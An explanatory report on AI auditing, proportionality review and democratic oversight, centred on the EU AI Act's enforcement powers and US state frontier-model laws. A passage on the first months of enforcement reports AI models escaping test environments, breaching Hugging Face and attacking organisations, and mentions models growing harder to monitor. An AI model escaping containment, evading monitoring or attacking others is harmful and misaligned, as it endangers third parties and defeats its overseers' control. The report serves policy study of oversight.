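# Independent testing, proportionate restriction and democratic review of AI systems

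## What testing, restriction and review mean

Governments that want to control the risks of artificial intelligence have to find out what a system does, decide whether to limit it, and answer to the public for both. Testers examine what the system does, and may work for the company that built it, a government institute or an outside organisation. A restriction is a legal limit on a system or on a use of it, such as a suspension, withdrawal or ban. In most democracies a court can strike down a restriction that goes too far. Democratic review is the process by which elected bodies and the public, separately from the courts, question and revise the rules under which testers and regulators act. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, although each law sets its own threshold for them and some disputes concern narrower tools such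 as face recognition.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might put several hundred questions about dangerous viruses to a model and count the useful answers. An audit checks whether a company's controls, claims and records meet a stated standard. The auditor might ask for the log of that virus test, confirm that the company ran it on the version it later released, and check whether the right manager approved the result.

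*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in finance, health and other fields, describes auditing as comparing a product's real behaviour with expectations set beforehand. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an external audit must give the people who rely on it a determination they can act on, such as a pass or a fail, whereas an evaluation can end in a number.

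Usage of these terms varies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count any measurement of a model, or of the company behind it, as evaluation. They want auditors to combine evaluation with verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. For example, an auditor may clear the flagship product without examining an internal version that has wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter a week after the test, or thieves may copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without safeguards.

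The same paper sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from a few weeks' work on one system to continuous verification that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 its authors thought existing practice reached the lowest level at best and the top two were not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. It gives little reason to doubt their observations that filters change and servers leak.

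### Who does the testing

The standard vocabulary comes from product safety. A first party is a maker checking its own product. A second party is the buyer or someone acting for the buyer, such as a consultant hired by a police force to check face-recognition software before signing the contract. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a third party as an organisation that neither side of the sale controls or influences. NIST, the American standards institute, gives government a separate, fourth role because of its part in regulation, whereas Raji and colleagues count a regulator's inspection of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit.

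Consultants paid by the developer are hard to classify. Some people call their work third-party because they belong to a separate firm; others deny that it is external at all, because the company being examined pays for it. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as an example of how a company can distort a consultant's work when it manages publication. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides much stronger evidence of how payment affects findings. In AI policy, "third-party testing" often covers anyone who neither built the system nor works for its developer, so the label alone is weak evidence of independence.

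Independent testing does not require an invitation from the developer. Journalists and academics often study AI products without privileged access. Specialists do not usually call this auditing, but it can expose what official testers miss. For years, NIST regularly tested face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades.

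The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classifies outside assessments by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning behind them, probe the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. All three can be useful, but an expert who helps design the company's test has a weaker claim to independence than one who chooses the method and reports the result.

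### What a tester can see

A tester's findings depend heavily on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches testing techniques to the access each one needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar scheme for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The table combines the main levels of access from both papers. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. "Fine-tuning" is further training on a smaller set of examples.

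| Access | What the tester can find | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: questions in, answers out | Harmful answers that ordinary users could meet; some ways round the safeguards | Whether a refusal reflects a lack of ability or a filter; many rare failures |
| Model without safeguards | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and of how much the filters hold back | Abilities that ordinary questions fail to bring out |
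| Weights, with the power to inspect and fine-tune | Dormant abilities, hidden triggers and weaknesses that questioning misses | How the company chose its data and made its decisions |
| Internal documents, data and test results | Flaws in training data or in the company's own tests; claims that its records do not support | The model's actual behaviour, unless the tester can also run it |

A company may give testers intermediate access, for instance by disclosing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities give a more precise estimate of the model's abilities than counting right and wrong answers.

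Companies reasonably object that deep access can expose their models. Outsiders can use those same probabilities to reconstruct parts of a model's design, and anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model without its filters. Casper and colleagues answer that testers can run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries would probably contain the risk, but concede that some newer privacy tools are still too inefficient to use reliably at scale.

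*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for question-and-answer access as the legal minimum because it produces evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's internal design, and is easy for testers to repeat. This is a sound argument for a minimum, but it does not address the complaint of Casper and colleagues that a developer who knows the questions can correct those particular answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

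Testers also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. But external testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the American company Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In so short a time, testers mostly reuse existing tests and catch the obvious problems.

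### The proportionality test

Once a regulator has evidence of danger, it still has to choose a response that is not excessive. European judges review that choice with the proportionality test, which consists of four questions:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim, important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure serve that aim?
3. Would a milder measure do?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the costs to the people it affects?

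Galetta's *The Principle of Proportionality as a Legal Tool* (2021) traces proportionality to German police law of around 1800. Its best-known expression came later from the jurist Fritz Fleiner, who said that the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons. Since a 1958 judgment on the licensing of pharmacies, German courts have examined suitability, necessity and balance in turn. The modern version has four questions and starts with the aim. Lord Reed set it out in his dissent in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about an order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets. The majority struck the order down as disproportionate, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) recounts.

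Under the German doctrine, a measure passes the second question if it advances the aim at all, which is a low bar. A milder alternative rules out a measure only if the alternative would achieve the aim equally well.

The European Court of Justice adopted the principle in the 1950s and 1960s, and Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights now contains it. The text, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, requires limits on rights to be necessary and to "genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others. It also requires a limit to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of the right, two conditions that the four questions leave out.

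How strictly judges apply the proportionality test depends on whose decision they are reviewing. In a Dutch case of 1976, the Court of Justice of the European Communities found that national rules on importing medicines went further than public health required, because milder rules would have worked as well. It was far more lenient in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), when it upheld a Community-wide ban on five growth hormones for livestock. Manufacturers argued that the ban was unenforceable, that information would calm consumers, and that the ban caused excessive losses. The Court replied that in farm policy it would overturn only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure, and it accepted the legislature's view that labelling was not enough. Italy's orders against the chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek raise the same questions about AI.

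### The American standards

American courts have no single equivalent. They classify the case first, and the class largely determines how much the government must prove. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, among other cases. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law is substantially related to an important interest. Courts use this standard for sex discrimination and for many rules that burden speech only incidentally. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied it to a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. Narrow tailoring resembles the third European question, but American judges seldom treat the fourth, weighing benefits against burdens, as a separate step.

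"Arbitrary and capricious" review comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and applies to decisions by government agencies. The judge examines the agency's reasoning, checking whether it looked at the relevant evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and explained its choice. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside an agency's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that explains its reasoning well may keep a severe measure that a European judge would reject as harsher than necessary.

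### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a feature that recommends doses of medicine. Independent testers ask it 1,000 questions and find that 30 of the answers could seriously injure someone. A regulator considers whether to require a warning, set an age limit, suspend the feature or ban the whole chatbot. Protecting health is a legitimate aim for any of these measures.

The warning costs little and leaves everyone free to use the product. It probably does some good, so it passes the second question. But if a trial shows that most users read the warning and take the dose anyway, the warning does not protect them as well as a stronger measure would, and the regulator may go further.

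An age limit fits the problem badly, since a wrong dose harms adults too. It would make sense only if the dangerous answers went mainly to teenagers.

Suspending the dose feature until the company repairs it removes most of the danger and leaves the rest of the chatbot running. But it also takes the feature away from people who used it well, such as a carer at night with no pharmacist to call. A judge would probably accept that loss for a few weeks, but less readily if the suspension had no end date. A ban on the whole chatbot fails the third question as long as the suspension works equally well. If users could still get the same bad doses by asking in ordinary conversation, the suspension would no longer achieve the aim, and a temporary ban might become necessary.

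An American court reviewing the ban as an agency decision would ask whether the agency had considered the suspension and why it had rejected it. If the court also treated the chatbot's answers as protected speech, which is contested, the government might have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

### The tools of democratic review

Legislatures and the public have several ways to examine such rules and the people who apply them:

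- In a committee inquiry, members of a legislature question witnesses, collect documents and publish recommendations.
- A power to veto delegated rules lets a legislature block detailed regulations that a law allows ministers or agencies to write.
- A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.
- A mandatory review date obliges the government to report by a set time on how a law has worked.
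- In a public consultation, officials publish a proposal and invite anyone to comment before they decide.
- A citizens' assembly brings together residents, whom the organisers usually select by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations.

These mechanisms differ most in what happens when nobody acts. A power with a sunset clause lapses, while a power subject to review continues even if the review date is missed or ignored. The veto matters most when a law leaves the substance to later regulations. In Britain, for example, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that they had not yet used this power as of October 2026.

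### Why each part needs the others

The regulator in the chatbot example could not choose between a suspension and a ban without an evaluation of how often the errors occurred and whether they continued after the feature was off. If the only figures came from the company, which would lose money from either measure, a judge would have good reason to doubt them. Independent figures can also be wrong. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

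Even a perfect test would not settle whether 30 dangerous answers in 1,000 are too many. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the standard for what is safe enough from the evidence that a company meets it, and auditors can supply only the evidence. The hormone case raised the same distinction. The manufacturers said there was scientific proof that the five hormones were safe. The Court of Justice of the European Communities declined to investigate, because national authorities disagreed about the danger and the legislature was entitled to respond to the concerns of the European Parliament and of consumer groups. That reasoning is open to criticism because it gives lawmakers great freedom wherever experts disagree, as they do about much of AI. Still, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and legislators, unlike testing firms and judges, have an electoral mandate to do so. But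 they cannot tell what level of risk they are accepting if they have only the developer's account of its own product.

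## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states and to any company that sells AI there, wherever it is based. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe toys and appliances from sale, enforce most of the rules on systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office has no separate legal identity, and under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

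### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk AI system, its developer must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. This process is called a conformity assessment, and Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| AI for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, or courts and elections | The developer |
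| Biometric systems whose developer has fully applied the official European standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes its place |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, usually a notified body |

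Developers assess their own systems in seven of the eight sensitive fields that the Act lists, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 43*. The exception is biometrics, where a developer can still avoid outside assessment by following the standards, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps of self-assessment. The developer first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It next examines its technical file to see whether the AI system complies. It then confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file. If all three checks succeed, the developer signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to read the file unless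 an authority later requests it.

A notified body reviews the quality system and the technical file, can obtain the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed, and it must give reasons for the request. This applies proportionality to testing by protecting the developer's secrets until milder inspection proves insufficient. The drawback is that the body gets the access that reveals dormant abilities and hidden triggers last, if at all. A certificate lasts up to four years for systems in the eight listed fields, and a substantial change requires a new assessment.

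### How states authorise and supervise notified bodies

A testing organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. Most applicants will submit a certificate from the national accreditation body; others must supply documents proving their competence. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant submitted a certificate and two months otherwise. If anyone objects, the Commission decides.

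Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that conflicts with their independent judgement. But the developer chooses and pays the notified body, and must agree before it can subcontract any of the work. Europe already relies on this arrangement for medical devices, where a scandal over faulty breast implants damaged confidence in it.

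If a national authority suspects that a notified body has become incompetent or careless, it must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's authorisation, depending on how serious the failure is. Developers who relied on the body also receive proportionate treatment. The authority must ensure that wrongly issued certificates are suspended or withdrawn, but a sound certificate can remain valid for nine months after the body loses its authorisation, provided that the authorities find no risk and another notified body takes over. If a member state fails to act against a failing body, the Commission can withdraw the authorisation.

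### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. General-purpose models do not need a certificate before release, and notified bodies have no role in checking them.

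In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out how companies can comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law, but have to show in some other way that they do.

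Signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, on top of their own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. The code has two exceptions:

- The company may skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model could need outside tests for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons.
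- The company may also proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models is reasonable, since repeating every test on every minor update would overload the few people able to do it. But the developer makes the comparison, mostly using its own measurements. The exception for a failed search for evaluators is more troubling, because a shortage of evaluators makes it easier to release a model without outside testing. The developer also decides whether the applicants were good enough and how much weight to give the added uncertainty.

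After a model's release, the code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. A company can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. These terms give researchers a safe harbour, but only with companies that have signed the code.

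The code leaves the meanings of "qualified" and "independent" open to argument, so the AI Office has begun to define them. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on finance and management, the areas where independence is hardest for evaluators whose income comes from the companies they test. The office describes the result as its current view, which may change, so the scores are not yet binding.

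### The Commission's powers over a model

The Commission does not have to accept the companies' results. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a developer has not declared a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and facts. It does not require the Commission to take any particular action, but it gives the Commission grounds to use its powers.

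MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations until its own enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months into that year.

The Commission can talk to the company informally or, under Article 91, formally request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

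The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, sets out what an evaluation may involve. Evaluators can obtain the model's weights and source code, the machines that run it, and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the test and learn the questions. This is far deeper access than most outside testers have had, and it addresses much of Casper and colleagues' complaint about audits in which testers see only questions and answers. For reasons of proportionality, the regulation requires the Commission to specify what it needs and by when. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation.

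When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider shared ownership, staff or management, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest measures. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article says "request", a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawal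 or recall, so any limit on those measures has to come from the general words "necessary and appropriate". A judge would probably read the whole proportionality test into those words, and the Commission would have trouble defending its decision if it had not first considered a milder measure.

The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of imposing a measure. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to the documents it relies on. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

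In urgent cases the Commission can skip most of the usual enforcement steps. Under the July regulation it may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the company appears to have broken the rules. This is a low standard of proof for a severe measure, and the article that creates the power sets no limit on how long the measure can last. The argument for the power is that a full evaluation could take months while a dangerous model remained in use.

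The Act defines recall of an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and withdrawal as stopping further supply. Either is technically simple for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. The Commission could stop a developer distributing an open-weight model, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

### When a national authority finds a risk

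National authorities are responsible for most AI systems, but not for general-purpose models, and they follow the procedure in Articles 79 to 82. Suppose a program for ranking job applicants is on sale across the EU, and Spain's authority receives evidence that the program marks down everyone over 50.

1. The authority needs sufficient reason to think that the program presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law counts a risk only if it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a trivial fault does not qualify. The authority then checks the program against all the Act's requirements, together with the public body that protects the right concerned.
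2. Before ordering anything, it normally gives the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. Every order must state its exact grounds.
3. If the program breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. Proportionality matters most here. If the company can repair the scoring in a week, a recall is hard to justify.
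4. If the company does too little, the authority itself restricts or bans the program in Spain. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and includes the evidence, the duration of the measure and the company's arguments.
5. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the alleged breach is of one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must restrict the program as well.
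6. If a state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults Spain and the company. It must decide within six months of Spain's notification, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If it approves the measure, every member state must act on it. If not, Spain must lift it.

The restriction therefore stands by default if the other authorities do not respond. A company could lose all 27 markets if one authority acts and the other 26 do nothing, perhaps for lack of staff to examine the file. The opposite default would be worse for the public, since a discriminatory program could stay on sale in any country whose regulator was slow. The company can still challenge the original order in the Spanish courts.

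The first variation, Article 80, lets the authority reclassify a system that its developer wrongly classified as not high-risk, and fine the developer if it did so to escape the rules. The second, Article 82, lets the authority demand changes to a system that is dangerous even though it complies with every requirement. The Commission then reviews whether the demand was justified. A certificate or signed declaration therefore gives no immunity, which is necessary if standards lag behind what systems can do.

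### How Parliament and governments keep control

The Act lets the Commission settle many details later through delegated acts, which can add uses to the high-risk list, change the threshold for systemic risk, or require assessment by notified bodies in the seven fields where developers now assess their own systems. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to object, which is difficult to assemble on a technical subject.

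Some important rules are not subject to this check. The July regulation on evaluations is an implementing act, for which the Commission needs the support of a committee of national officials. Parliament can complain that such an act exceeds the law but cannot veto it. Parliament therefore did not vote on the final details of the power to keep a model off the market on a first impression. It did not vote on the code of practice either.

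Article 112, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, including whether Europe needs a separate AI agency. The Act's rules do not expire automatically on these dates.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act. It argued that companies could not prepare for the high-risk rules while standards were missing and many countries had not yet named their authorities or testing bodies. Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026, then agreed a text with the Council and adopted its formal position on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.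 The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk duties.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
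| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus enlarges the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, and reduces paperwork for smaller firms. It also instructs the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that the Commission can reduce the AI duties for those products. It will do so through delegated acts, which will give Parliament and the Council a veto over how far the exemptions go.

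The Commission now has its full powers over the most capable models, although developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. National authorities can act against banned practices and missing labels. But Spain's authority could not yet enforce the high-risk requirements against the hiring program in the example, because those requirements do not apply until December 2027. Until then, applicants over 50 would have to rely on older discrimination law.

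### The first months of enforcement

The new powers took effect as AI companies were disclosing security breaches by their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

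The AI Office moved to formal steps fairly quickly, although European Commission guidance describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first tool of choice, both before and after August. On 24 August, it sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such developers and had found the earlier supervision very cooperative.

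On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded the companies that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, regards this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Dublin in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control over models. The Commission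 asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before release, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk.

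After four months, the Commission had publicly used only its milder powers with these two companies, as would be advisable under a proportionality test while the facts remain unclear. So neither the deep access allowed by Article 92 nor the recall power in Article 93 has been tested in a dispute with a company willing to fight it in court.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics most often object that the Act relies too heavily on developers' own word. In an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026, The Future Society and other groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that even the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, including how much computing power they used and what their tests found.

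The Act's drafters limited outside assessment of high-risk systems, at least at first, because product certifiers had little experience of judging software that decides who gets a job or a loan. Authorities can inspect the developer's file later and order changes. The certifiers' inexperience was a fair reason in 2024, but it justifies only a temporary limit. The Commission may extend outside assessment once notified bodies have the capacity, but the Act sets no date by which it must decide. Later inspection also depends on regulators being in place. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to European Parliament researchers cited by 高.

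The shortage of notified bodies and the delay to the standards make each other worse. A biometrics developer can assess its own system only if it applies official standards. Until those standards exist, every such developer must find a notified body, of which there are few. Defenders of the Omnibus reply that the extra 16 months give both the standards and the notified bodies time to catch up, and that organisations already authorised under certain product laws can now use a single application to qualify for AI as well. That should help with medical devices, where experienced testers exist, but less with biometrics, where many testers will be starting from scratch. Supporters of the delay also tend to overlook that people harmed by faulty systems in the meantime will lack the protection the Act promised them for 2026.

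Small companies complain about cost, because a firm of ten people needs much the same technical file as a firm of ten thousand. The Act already required notified bodies to take account of a developer's size and avoid unnecessary burdens. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for small firms and extends the concession to "small mid-caps", a category that includes companies with several hundred employees. Lighter testing is harder to defend than lighter paperwork, because a small firm's program can turn away as many applicants as a large firm's. The Act strikes roughly the right balance by letting notified bodies reduce the burden on small developers while still requiring the rigour needed for compliance.

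The main constraint on overseeing general-purpose models is a shortage of public expertise. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can hire outside experts, call on the scientific panel and use the work of the companies' own external evaluators, but all of these draw on the same small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the developers or would like to. A unit of that size cannot repeat the tests on every new model. It could pick a few important results, demand the model's weights and check whether the company reported those results correctly, which would give other developers a reason to report carefully.

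## State laws in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted for a stricter one. All four measures focus on catastrophes and let developers write their own safety rules. They differ mainly in how much outsiders check those rules and the models.

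California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state then turned to a gentler approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared three state bills that followed the veto and found that all three departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

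### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

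A large developer has five main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights.
- By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments.
- It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
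- It must regularly send the same office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These stay confidential, as the California Assembly (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill.
- It must not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while under the AI Act the same company could face a fine of €15 million. Governor Newsom's office (2025) also describes a form of democratic review, in which the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year.

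SB 53 does not require third-party testing. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, and each model report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

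ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

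Other critics think the law asks too much. According to the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, detailed public reports could expose trade secrets and vulnerabilities and burden companies heavily. The law partly addresses these concerns by letting developers redact sensitive passages if they describe what they removed and why. But without an auditor who can read the full version, the public has to trust the company's reasons for the redactions.

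### What the Carnegie study found

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It starts from the dilemma that a government may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. According to the study, SB 53's main value is that it offers a way out by producing evidence on which to base later rules.

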